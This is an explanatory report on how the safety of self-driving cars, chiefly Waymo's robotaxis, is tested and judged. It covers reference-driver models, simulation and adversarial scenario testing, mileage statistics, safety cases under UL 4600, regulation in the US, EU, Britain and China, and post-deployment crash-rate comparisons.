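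Choosing a level means deciding how much risk the public should accept, so a public body should make the final choice. Companies and researchers can propose models, and a regulator can decide their settings and which conflicts the test uses. Regulation 157 shows that this is feasible, but also that an official model can be crude. Waymo says it is working with regulators and the standards body SAE to reach a consensus. The settings may need to differ between countries. Schumann and colleagues note that their model reflects British and North American driving, and that some expectations, such as when a car may turn right on red, don't apply everywhere.

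### What the comparison leaves out

These tests mostly concern conflicts that someone else starts. Scanlon's team also put Waymo's system in the place of 52 drivers who had caused a fatal conflict, and it repeated none of their errors. But records of human crashes contain human errors, such as running a red light, so they are unlikely to reveal mistakes characteristic of robotaxis, such as three cars following one another into the same closed lane. The tests by Kusano and colleagues also don't cover cases where the car stops or swerves to avoid one collision and a third road user then hits it.

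A score based on collisions and injuries also does not count rule-breaking that causes no harm. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus scores the same as one that waits, unless a child is in the way. A less careful car can even score better. In one group of pedestrian conflicts, a new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one because it braked early and hard, while the old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the system still met the standard.

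Unfamiliar situations are harder still. Before the San Francisco launch, Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and, according to simulation, prevented a collision while the car was responding to another road user. The existing tests didn't cover 106 of these cases, or 25%. Many of the 106 involved ordinary events, such as a vehicle leaving a driveway in a new way, and Waymo could add them to the test set.

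There may be no recordings from which to estimate how a careful driver would respond to a burning car or a flooded road. Reaction time may also be the wrong measure, because a driver at the edge of a flood mainly has to decide whether to enter the water. ReD could in principle calculate a response to such a scene, but someone would first have to specify the driver's preferences and beliefs about water. Without human data, nobody could check whether the result was realistic. The published model also omits the effects of fog, glare and darkness on eyesight. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by testing people on unusual scenes in driving simulators, as they already do with oncoming cars.

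### Access to a company's yardstick

Waymo chooses the reference driver, the settings and the conflicts it uses to judge its own cars. Particle News' *Waymo and TU Delft publish Reference Driver to model human precrash behavior* reports that independent researchers and safety experts want outside access to the benchmark, though its summary doesn't identify them.

Waymo can reply that it has released the research code. The licence allows research, teaching and benchmarking in scientific publications, but it doesn't let a rival company use the code commercially to assess its own cars. A university team could change the settings, try new conflicts and publish cases in which the model drives badly, which is a substantial answer to the concern about the model itself. To check Waymo's comparison, outsiders would also need the settings Waymo uses in practice, its test conflicts and its driving software's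 results in each one.

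## Testing in simulation and on closed tracks

To compare a self-driving system with a reference driver, testers need a set of situations, called scenarios, in which to put both. In simulation or on a closed track, they can choose a scenario, repeat it and change one detail at a time, while on public roads they have to work with whatever situations arise. The results are useful only if the chosen scenarios resemble the ones the car will meet and the simulated traffic and sensors behave enough like real ones.

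### From a sentence to a runnable test

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario takes one value from every range, and only this version can run in a simulator or on a track. *SceML* (2021) gives a small example:

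| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m, car speed 1.0–2.0 m/s, bicycle speed 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m, car speed 1.3 m/s, bicycle speed 1.0 m/s |

To turn the concrete scenario into a test, engineers also have to specify the correct behaviour, such as letting the bicycle pass.

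Ten values for each of the three parameters give 1,000 concrete scenarios. A realistic version would also vary the bicycle's starting position, the light, the road surface, any parked cars and much else. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion scenarios, and a computer running one per second would need more than 300 years to finish them.

A coarser grid is quicker to run but may miss the worst cases. If the car hits the bicycle only when the bicycle travels at 1.02 to 1.06 m/s, a grid with steps of 0.1 m/s misses the collision. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a study in which a grid overlooked scenarios more critical than those it included. Testers who use a grid assume that outcomes change smoothly between neighbouring points. This assumption is reasonable for braking distances but less so for perception, where a slight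 change in appearance can switch an object's label, as happened repeatedly in the Tempe crash.

A logical scenario leaves out part of the situation even before anyone chooses a grid. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) assumes that a logical scenario can never fully capture the verbal one, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. The bicycle example has no parameter for whether the cyclist has seen the car.

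### Known and unknown dangers

A car can be dangerous even when none of its parts has failed, for example because its software misinterprets a scene. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, is the international standard for this kind of danger. It divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know about them and whether they cause the system to behave hazardously:

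| Area | Scenarios | What testing can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Confirm that the system still handles them after a software change |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Measure the risk and check whether a modification has reduced it |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Find examples and estimate the remaining risk |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Add examples to area 1 |

A scenario's area depends on the software as well as the road. Waymo's August 2025 release put the scenario of waiting for a school bus into area 3, and it moved to area 2 once the company learned of the fault. The repair should have moved it to area 1, but the later incidents suggest that some versions of the scenario remained hazardous.

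Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area reflects how many scenarios it contains, not their risk. One common scenario that leads to severe crashes can matter more than a thousand rare ones that lead to scratches. Developers can assess known dangers one by one, but for unknown ones the standard relies on statistical evidence, such as long test drives and random variation of scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are.

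### Concentrating on rare danger

Testers can make dangerous events more common in simulation than they are on the road, then correct the result mathematically. This is called importance sampling:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ I(x_i) × P(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here n is the number of test runs, and I(x_i) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x_i) is the probability of that run's events in natural traffic, and q(x_i) is their probability in the test. The ratio P/q reduces the weight of crashes that the test makes more common.

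Suppose another car cuts in sharply once in 10,000 runs of natural traffic, and the system crashes in 10% of those cases. The true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. If the testers put a sharp cut-in into half of 1,000 runs, they should see about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. The testers would need more than five million runs of natural traffic for an equally precise estimate.

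The formula is correct on average as long as the test includes every event that could cause a crash, but a single set of tests can still give a misleading estimate. Suppose the system also crashes once in 50,000 ordinary runs, for a reason nobody suspects. The true rate is then about 3 in 100,000, but the 500 ordinary runs in the test have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. In the other 99% of cases, the testers would underestimate the rate by a factor of three. Importance sampling therefore saves the most effort when the testers already know which situations are dangerous.

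### Adversaries that learn when to attack

Choosing the test probabilities by hand is manageable for one kind of cut-in, but not for traffic in which many cars make a new decision every fraction of a second. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set these probabilities (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Most of the simulated cars drive like the people in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network raises the chance that the car posing the greatest threat will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

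Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a related task. Feng and colleagues solved this by training only on the moments when a crash was possible, which in most of their experiments meant discarding more than 99% of the time steps. They then compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Learned adversaries | Speed-up |
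|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the first row, they also ran about 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the two methods gave matching crash rates, which is strong evidence that the mathematics works. The larger speed-ups were not checked this way because a real car couldn't complete 25 million runs on a track. The "natural" traffic was also simulated, so if it differs from real traffic, both methods will give the same wrong crash rate.

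The adversaries are based on a 2021 method by Feng, Yan and colleagues, who showed that adding a few hostile moves to otherwise natural traffic could greatly reduce the mileage needed for testing. A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), uses the same kind of learning to create adaptive test traffic.

Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, instead try to represent American driving with a small set of real cases. From about 56,000 fifteen-second recordings, including 90 crashes, they selected 118 and weighted each so that together they resembled the full collection. Because of the weights, a system that failed five of the lowest-weighted cases would have an estimated crash rate far below that of human drivers, while a system that failed five heavily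 weighted cases would have one about 14 times as high as that of human drivers.

As a check, Qian and colleagues scored the human drivers in the recordings, who should have scored exactly 1 on this scale. They scored 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. A score near 1 on 118 cases could therefore come from a system that crashes less than half as often as people or three times as often. The selection also left out single-vehicle crashes, so it can't test for failures like driving into a flood or a construction pit.

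### How simulated road users can mislead

A closed-loop test needs other road users, and each way of simulating them can distort the result in either direction:

| Simulated road users | How a bad system can look good | How a good system can look bad |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | A driver who yielded in the recording yields again, however confusingly the system behaves | The car behind runs into the system because it braked earlier than the recorded driver |
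| Rule-based drivers | They always brake in time when the system cuts in | They never open a gap, so a considerate system can't merge |
| Learned agents | They seldom do anything unusual, because their training data seldom includes it | They drift out of their lane and hit the system |
| Cognitive models | A driver who is never distracted avoids crashes that real people wouldn't | A badly chosen setting makes pedestrians hesitate too long, so the system waits for them |

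For example, a robotaxi that creeps forward at a four-way stop could pass a test with replayed traffic. The other cars would move as they did in the recording, regardless of what the robotaxi did, so the standoffs that Brown filmed would never develop.

Cognitive models are attractive for simulation because developers can deliberately include human limits such as slow reactions. The University of Leeds' *Lack of simulations hampering driverless vehicle revolution* presents Markkula's model as a step towards such simulations. In *An active inference model of car following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues found that their cognitive model predicted drivers' control of their cars significantly better than a standard rule-based model, and about as accurately as neural networks in three of four evaluations. However, following another car is one of the simplest interactions, and a busy junction requires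 much more of a model.

### Recent scores for realism

Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge is a common test of whether simulated traffic looks natural. *ECoSim* (2026) explains that each program generates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users. The test measures how probable the recorded events were, given the simulated ones. If the simulated cars nearly always keep a 30-metre gap but the real one kept 10 metres, the score falls. According to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), the measures cover how road users move, how far apart they are and whether they stay on the road. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

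The scores below come from that study, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026):

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.3985 |
| SUMO, rule-based | 0.653 |
| Agents that learned only by driving among copies of themselves | 0.68 |
| TrafficBots V1.5, learned | 0.6988 |
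| CNeVA, learned and controllable | 0.7145 |
| Agents that learned among copies of themselves, with a little human data | 0.725 |
| SMART-tiny, trained on 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |

Small differences in this table mean little because the SUMO result is from 2024, and *RLFTSim* (2026) notes that the 2025 version of the score has its own weights and a new measure for running red lights.

A high score also doesn't guarantee sensible driving. SMART-tiny scored best of the three kinds of agent in the self-play study, but it had a worse collision rate than the others and completed fewer of its tasks. A tester who chose it for its realism could blame the self-driving system for collisions that the simulated traffic caused. The eight-second limit rules out long negotiations, such as the 30-second standoffs that one driver recalled in San Francisco. The recordings show how people responded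 to the driving they met, so they can't show whether simulated people would respond realistically to a robotaxi that behaves differently.

### How well simulation matches the road

Even if a simulator models traffic perfectly, it can misrepresent the car. If it lets the system detect a pedestrian 0.2 seconds earlier than the real sensors would, a simulated car travelling at 40 km/h has an extra 2.2 metres in which to react, enough to turn a collision into a near miss.

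*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce road testing and finds that none could fully replace it. It concludes that current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles aren't accurate enough for simulation to replace road testing entirely, and warns that small inaccuracies can grow as they pass through the system.

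Developers can avoid some of these errors by feeding recorded sensor data to new software, provided they have validated the replay. If they replace a camera or mount it somewhere else, the old recordings no longer show what the car would now detect. Betschinske and colleagues found one company that claimed in 2021 that it could convert recordings for new sensors, but it had published no details of the method.

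Direct evidence that simulated crash rates match real ones is scarce, partly because real crashes are too rare for a quick comparison. Near misses are more common. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and colleagues that used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate collision rates from the closest encounters in ordinary driving. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting crashes, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. A developer could similarly check a simulator by comparing its near misses with those of the real fleet. Agreement would be good evidence that the simulator reproduces common conflicts, but little evidence that it reproduces situations such as a police officer directing traffic with hand signals.

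### What tracks and supervised driving add

Closed-track tests use a real car instead of a simulated one, so the brakes, tyres and sensors behave as they would on the road. Testers can stage a rare event repeatedly, using soft targets in place of other cars. But each test takes time to set up, all the moving objects have to arrive at the right moment, and testers can't exactly reproduce weather such as fog. The surroundings are also much simpler than a city street.

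Feng and colleagues combined simulation with track testing. They drove a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on empty tracks in Michigan while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The car could brake and steer without the risk of hitting anyone. However, its lidar can't detect a virtual car, so this setup tests planning and control better than perception.

Supervised driving on public roads adds events that nobody thought to stage. Reviewing test drivers' takeovers, as Waymo did before its San Francisco launch, is a good way to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. But a takeover prevents anyone from seeing how the encounter would have ended, so the review still depends on simulation. If the simulation makes other drivers too cooperative, a necessary takeover could look needless. Supervised driving also finds rare events slowly. Waymo's current freeway tests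 with specialists behind the wheel will expose its cars to real closures, but only those that road crews happen to set up along their routes.

### What a scenario library leaves out

Developers can extend a library by varying what it already contains. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, a simulator that recreates failures found by Meteor, the company's data-mining tool, and varies the obstacles, roads, light and weather. Mobileye deliberately excludes "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will practically never recur. This makes sense for training, since the car would gain little from learning any one of them, but these events still count towards the total risk in a safety assessment.

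Learned adversaries can find situations that nobody wrote down. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, three cars boxed in the vehicle under test and caused a crash. But each car could only accelerate, brake or change lanes, so they could not create situations such as a burning car or a lane closed with cones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method varies only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and suggest extending it to conditions such as weather.

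Scene generators need someone to name the hazard first. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), for example, turns descriptions such as "clutter" or "narrow passage" into simulated layouts and flags those in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit.

Several methods, including the Good-Turing estimate, indicate how much a scenario library is missing. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by Hauer and colleagues that calculates the probability that the recordings so far have missed a scenario type of a given frequency. If the recordings are independent, a type with probability p is still missing after n recordings with probability (1 − p)^n. For a type that makes up one scenario in 10,000, that is 37% after 10,000 recordings and 1% after 46,000. But if there are 1,000 such types, about ten will still be missing after 46,000 recordings.

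Other measures, by de Gelder and colleagues, estimate how completely a collection covers the operational design domain or the activities in a set of recordings. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough.

Gaps in the scenario library matter when developers convert test results into an overall risk. De Gelder and colleagues calculate this risk by multiplying how often each kind of scenario occurs per hour by how often the system fails in it, then adding up the results. A scenario missing from the library adds nothing to the total, just as if the system handled it perfectly.

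All these estimates also depend on how people categorize the scenarios. A library with a category for "person beside a stop sign" would count Koopman's two scenes, the pedestrian leaning on a stop sign's pole and the roadworker holding a stop sign, as the same type. Its coverage figure would therefore be the same with or without the roadworker scene.

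## Safety cases, mileage and permission to deploy

A developer has to decide whether a vehicle may drive without a human before the vehicle has any record of doing so. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet can't drive far enough in road tests to measure how often they happen.

### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a vehicle is involved in r deaths per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, testers must drive so far that a vehicle with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives:

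n = −ln(1 − C) / r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by that rate, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

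The test is also very hard to pass. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure a rate precisely, and to show that a vehicle is 20% better than human drivers:

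| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

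The death rate for human driving changes during such a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting people.

Robotaxi fleets are now much larger than the hundred cars in the calculation. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the company's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million, so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in six months. The total is now close to 275 million, but the formula assumes that one unchanging system drove every mile.

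### When the software changes

Even at its pace in early 2026, Waymo would need more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single version of its software. It changes the software much more often than that, so no release would ever qualify if each had to start its mileage from zero.

Counting all the old miles towards a new release would be wrong too. Waymo's August 2025 update made cars drive past stopped school buses, a fault that the millions of miles driven before it could not have revealed. How much old evidence still applies depends on what changed. A new map of one car park has little bearing on braking for pedestrians, while a new prediction network could affect almost every decision.

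Waymo tests a new release and also uses driving data from earlier versions that behave similarly enough, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). It then compares the new release's predicted collision rate with those of its predecessors. Someone has to judge which earlier behaviour is still relevant, because mileage alone can't determine that.

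### A safety case for roadworks

A safety case sets out such judgements so that other people can challenge them. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence consists of test results and records, and the argument explains why they are enough to support that claim.

A short, made-up case for driving a robotaxi on freeways might start with the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk to people working in closed lanes. Four narrower claims could support it:

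| Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a closed lane at least 150 metres ahead | Detection results on closures kept out of training, listed by layout, light and weather | Repeated misses of one layout |
| It stays out even when merging traffic pushes it towards the cones | Closed-loop simulation and track tests with real cones | A car enters a lane it had recognised as closed |
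| If it does get in, it stops before it endangers anyone | Track tests with dummies, and response times of remote staff | A car drives on, or help comes too late |
| After one car fails, the others avoid the place | Drills that time the warning to the fleet | A second car enters the same closure |

The 150 metres is based on the distance the car needs to stop from 65 mph. Steady braking at 3 m/s² takes about 140 metres, and the car also needs a moment to respond. The argument linking the claims is that a car can hurt a worker only if it misses or ignores the closure and then fails to stop, and that a quick warning limits how often this can happen.

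The mileage formula is more useful here if testers count closures instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 closures without an incursion, which is feasible for a large fleet. But the closures have to be separate events and representative of those the cars will meet, so sending 100 cars past the same cones would provide little more evidence than sending one.

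The events of 2026 would have defeated several of these claims. Waymo's cars entered closures again after the June update, and three cars entered the same closure on US 101. Stating in advance which findings would defeat a claim makes it harder to dismiss each new incident as isolated.

Developers have an incentive to collect favourable evidence, and critics have long warned that safety cases encourage this. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges the concern. At Waymo, people who didn't develop the test methods write the case, and a separate internal reviewer checks it for bias. They all work for Waymo, so these safeguards are weaker than a review by someone who would lose nothing if the launch were delayed.

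### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is the main American standard for safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard's latest expansion, which added trucks. The standard requires a safety case to cover everything that safety depends on, including matters beyond the driving itself, such as maintenance.

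A developer following UL 4600 must keep a log of hazards and work through long lists of prompts about what could go wrong. Assessors mainly check that the safety case is well formed and reasonably complete. This can expose a missing argument, such as when a safety case covers roadworks but not night-time closures. But a developer could satisfy the standard and still be wrong about the conditions the vehicle will meet on the road.

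UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* says its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and expects design teams to add hazards that its lists omit. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains why carmakers' older standards don't fill this role. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. A driverless vehicle needs one argument that covers both, along with the service around the vehicle.

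### Absence of unreasonable risk

The usual top-level claim in a safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under the standards that Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral norms. The limit therefore depends on a social judgement, and testing cannot determine it.

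Developers set acceptance criteria, which state what has to be true, and validation targets, which are the values that would show it is true. For example, "the car respects lane closures" is a criterion, and "fewer than one incursion per 1,000 closures" is a target.

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a release is ready. They cover very different things:

- **Conflicts:** how well the car avoids collisions that others start, compared with a reference driver such as NIEON, and its predicted collision rate.
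- **Conduct:** compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car stops improperly or gets stranded.
- **Severe and unresolved risks:** performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and the worst plausible result of each known bug.
- **Engineering and operations:** hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verified requirements, risk management, and monitoring of cars in service.

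Each criterion has an owner who reports on it. A committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues note that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. They don't publish the targets in the paper, and argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see which criteria Waymo considers, but not how well a release has to do on them.

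### Situations nobody has listed

No one can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of, but a safety case can include a claim about how quickly the operator will detect such situations and limit the damage. Waymo's criteria include the rate at which testers discover new kinds of dangerous scenario. If that rate is still high, many more kinds probably remain undiscovered, by the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate.

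The company also releases new software in stages. It starts with part of the fleet, caps the total mileage, and allocates more miles to cities where it understands the conditions better. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog from a release. Staff compare the cars' performance with the predictions made before approval and can suspend part or all of the service.

The cap limits harm, but it also limits what the company can learn. Suppose a release has an unknown fault that appears once in 10 million miles. A first stage of one million miles has only a 10% chance of revealing it. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, the full fleet would meet the fault about once every 18 days. Staged release therefore catches frequent faults well but rare ones much less well.

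What the company monitors also matters, since crash statistics omit incidents such as a car driving between cones without hitting anyone. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, and that companies should fix a new kind of failure the first time they see it.

Someone also has to use the authority to stop, and a regulator with power over a permit can do so when a company still trusts its own repair. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in spring 2026. In November, it sent out another update and kept its cars on the freeways until California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted them.

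### What authorities require

Authorities disagree about whether a developer should prove its case before launch or answer for problems afterwards:

| Place | Permission before driverless passenger service | Main safety test |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | None for a car that meets ordinary vehicle standards | The maker certifies the car itself, and NHTSA can act against unreasonable risks |
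| California | A DMV deployment permit and a permit from the utilities commission to carry passengers | The maker specifies the operational design domain and certifies that the car can obey traffic law in it |
| European Union | Type approval of the driving system, plus any local permission for the service | No unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline |
| Britain | Authorisation of the vehicle and a licence for the operator | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |
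| China | Approval through national pilots and city permits | Staged testing, with conditions that vary by city |

**United States.** Federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. A maker that wants to leave out required equipment, such as a steering wheel, can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, as drafted in the House in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. The Stay in Your Lane Act, which Senator Markey co-sponsored in 2025, would make them define an operational design domain and keep their vehicles inside it.

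California has gone further. A Waymo filing with the utilities commission includes the DMV's approval letter of 21 November 2025 and a map of the approved domain. Because the permit covers particular conditions, the DMV could remove freeways from it in 2026 without closing the whole service. A state law also lets police send the operator a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices cover some failures that crash reports miss.

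In 2026 the DMV opened its permit system to heavy trucks. The Teamsters union sued to overturn the new rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that days later Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test such trucks.

UN Regulation 157 includes a numerical model of a competent driver. It covers only cars whose human driver must take over on request, so it doesn't authorise robotaxis. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving add requirements for a safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

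The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully driverless vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that it and Regulation 157 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Only the EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the vehicle's operational design domain. It also gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Proving from mileage alone that a vehicle meets this figure would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph, so the figure is useful only alongside other evidence.

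Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. This is stricter than matching the average driver. The Act also makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives, and lets the authorities suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It sets no method for measuring a careful and competent driver, so the choice of reference driver and its settings may decide whether a vehicle passes.

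**China.** National ministries run pilots for highly automated vehicles, and cities such as Shenzhen and Beijing have their own regulations. In 2023 the transport ministry issued guidelines calling for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars, though the jobs differ. The Chinese guidelines treat human backup as a condition of the service, while American federal rules let companies decide how many people to use.

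### Crash rates after deployment

Crash records can be used to check decisions made before launch. In the best-known peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles. They found that the largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

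Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles. The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, weighted towards the places where its cars drive most. This table derives the counts from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
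|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but errors in the benchmark could still distort them. Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark also varies by city. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the human benchmark is almost three times as high in San Francisco, which is the main reason the reduction is 90% there and 65% in Los Angeles.

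Robotaxis also often travel empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes reported to NHTSA, so there were fewer people to injure. In a sample of comparable crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of all driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those in which the driverless car was occupied. If every Waymo car had been occupied and injuries had risen in that proportion, the reduction without the reporting correction would be about 59%. This calculation is rough because trips with passengers also differ in route and time of day, but a large benefit remains.

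Independent research also found fewer crashes. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues that found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. An earlier study of insurance claims, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re carried out that study with Waymo, so it is less independent, though the claims come from people with a reason to report damage.

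Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, which needs no mileage data. Crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, and crashes involving a single vehicle, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead. Jang found no sign, in how the cars were moving at impact, that abrupt braking led to these crashes.

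The written accounts are less reliable, because the operators supply them. Of 112 accounts of crashes in which an airbag deployed, at least 20 didn't mention the airbag. Using a language model to sort the accounts added more errors. About a quarter of the crash types that could be checked were wrong.

Other companies' safety is much harder to judge. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates.

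The results also test Waymo's forecasts only loosely. Its simulations of old fatal crashes predicted a 93% lower risk of serious injury when another driver started the conflict, close to the 95% reduction recorded in actual service. But the simulations covered a handful of fatal conflicts in one Arizona city, while the service record covers all serious crashes in five areas, so the match may be a coincidence. A proper check would require Waymo to publish its predictions for each release beforehand.

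### Why a safer fleet can still need a restriction

After the November restriction, Potter noted that Waymo had used its 95% and 82% figures in earlier disputes over safety. Those figures can be correct and the DMV can still be right, because an average can hide a specific hazard. Waymo's filings mention at least 24 incursions into closed freeway lanes in 2026. If each had a 2% chance of seriously injuring a worker, the expected total would be about half an injury, too little to notice beside the 55 serious crashes the fleet appears to have avoided.

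However, the DMV could keep most of the benefit by leaving the cars on ordinary streets and removing them only from the roads where the fault occurred. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% reduction is not evidence that the cars drive well there. The people at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi and had only a row of cones to protect them.

Repeated failures strengthen the case for acting. Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes after two rounds of repairs, so the company's assurance about a third round deserved less weight until someone had tested those repairs.

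A reasonable argument against the restriction is that it could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway ride with a human driver instead. Settling this would require knowing how often robotaxis and human drivers crash on the same freeways, and how often each drives into a closed lane. Waymo's published comparison contains none of these figures. The company is best placed to supply the figures for its own vehicles, and a regulator can reasonably keep the restriction until it does.
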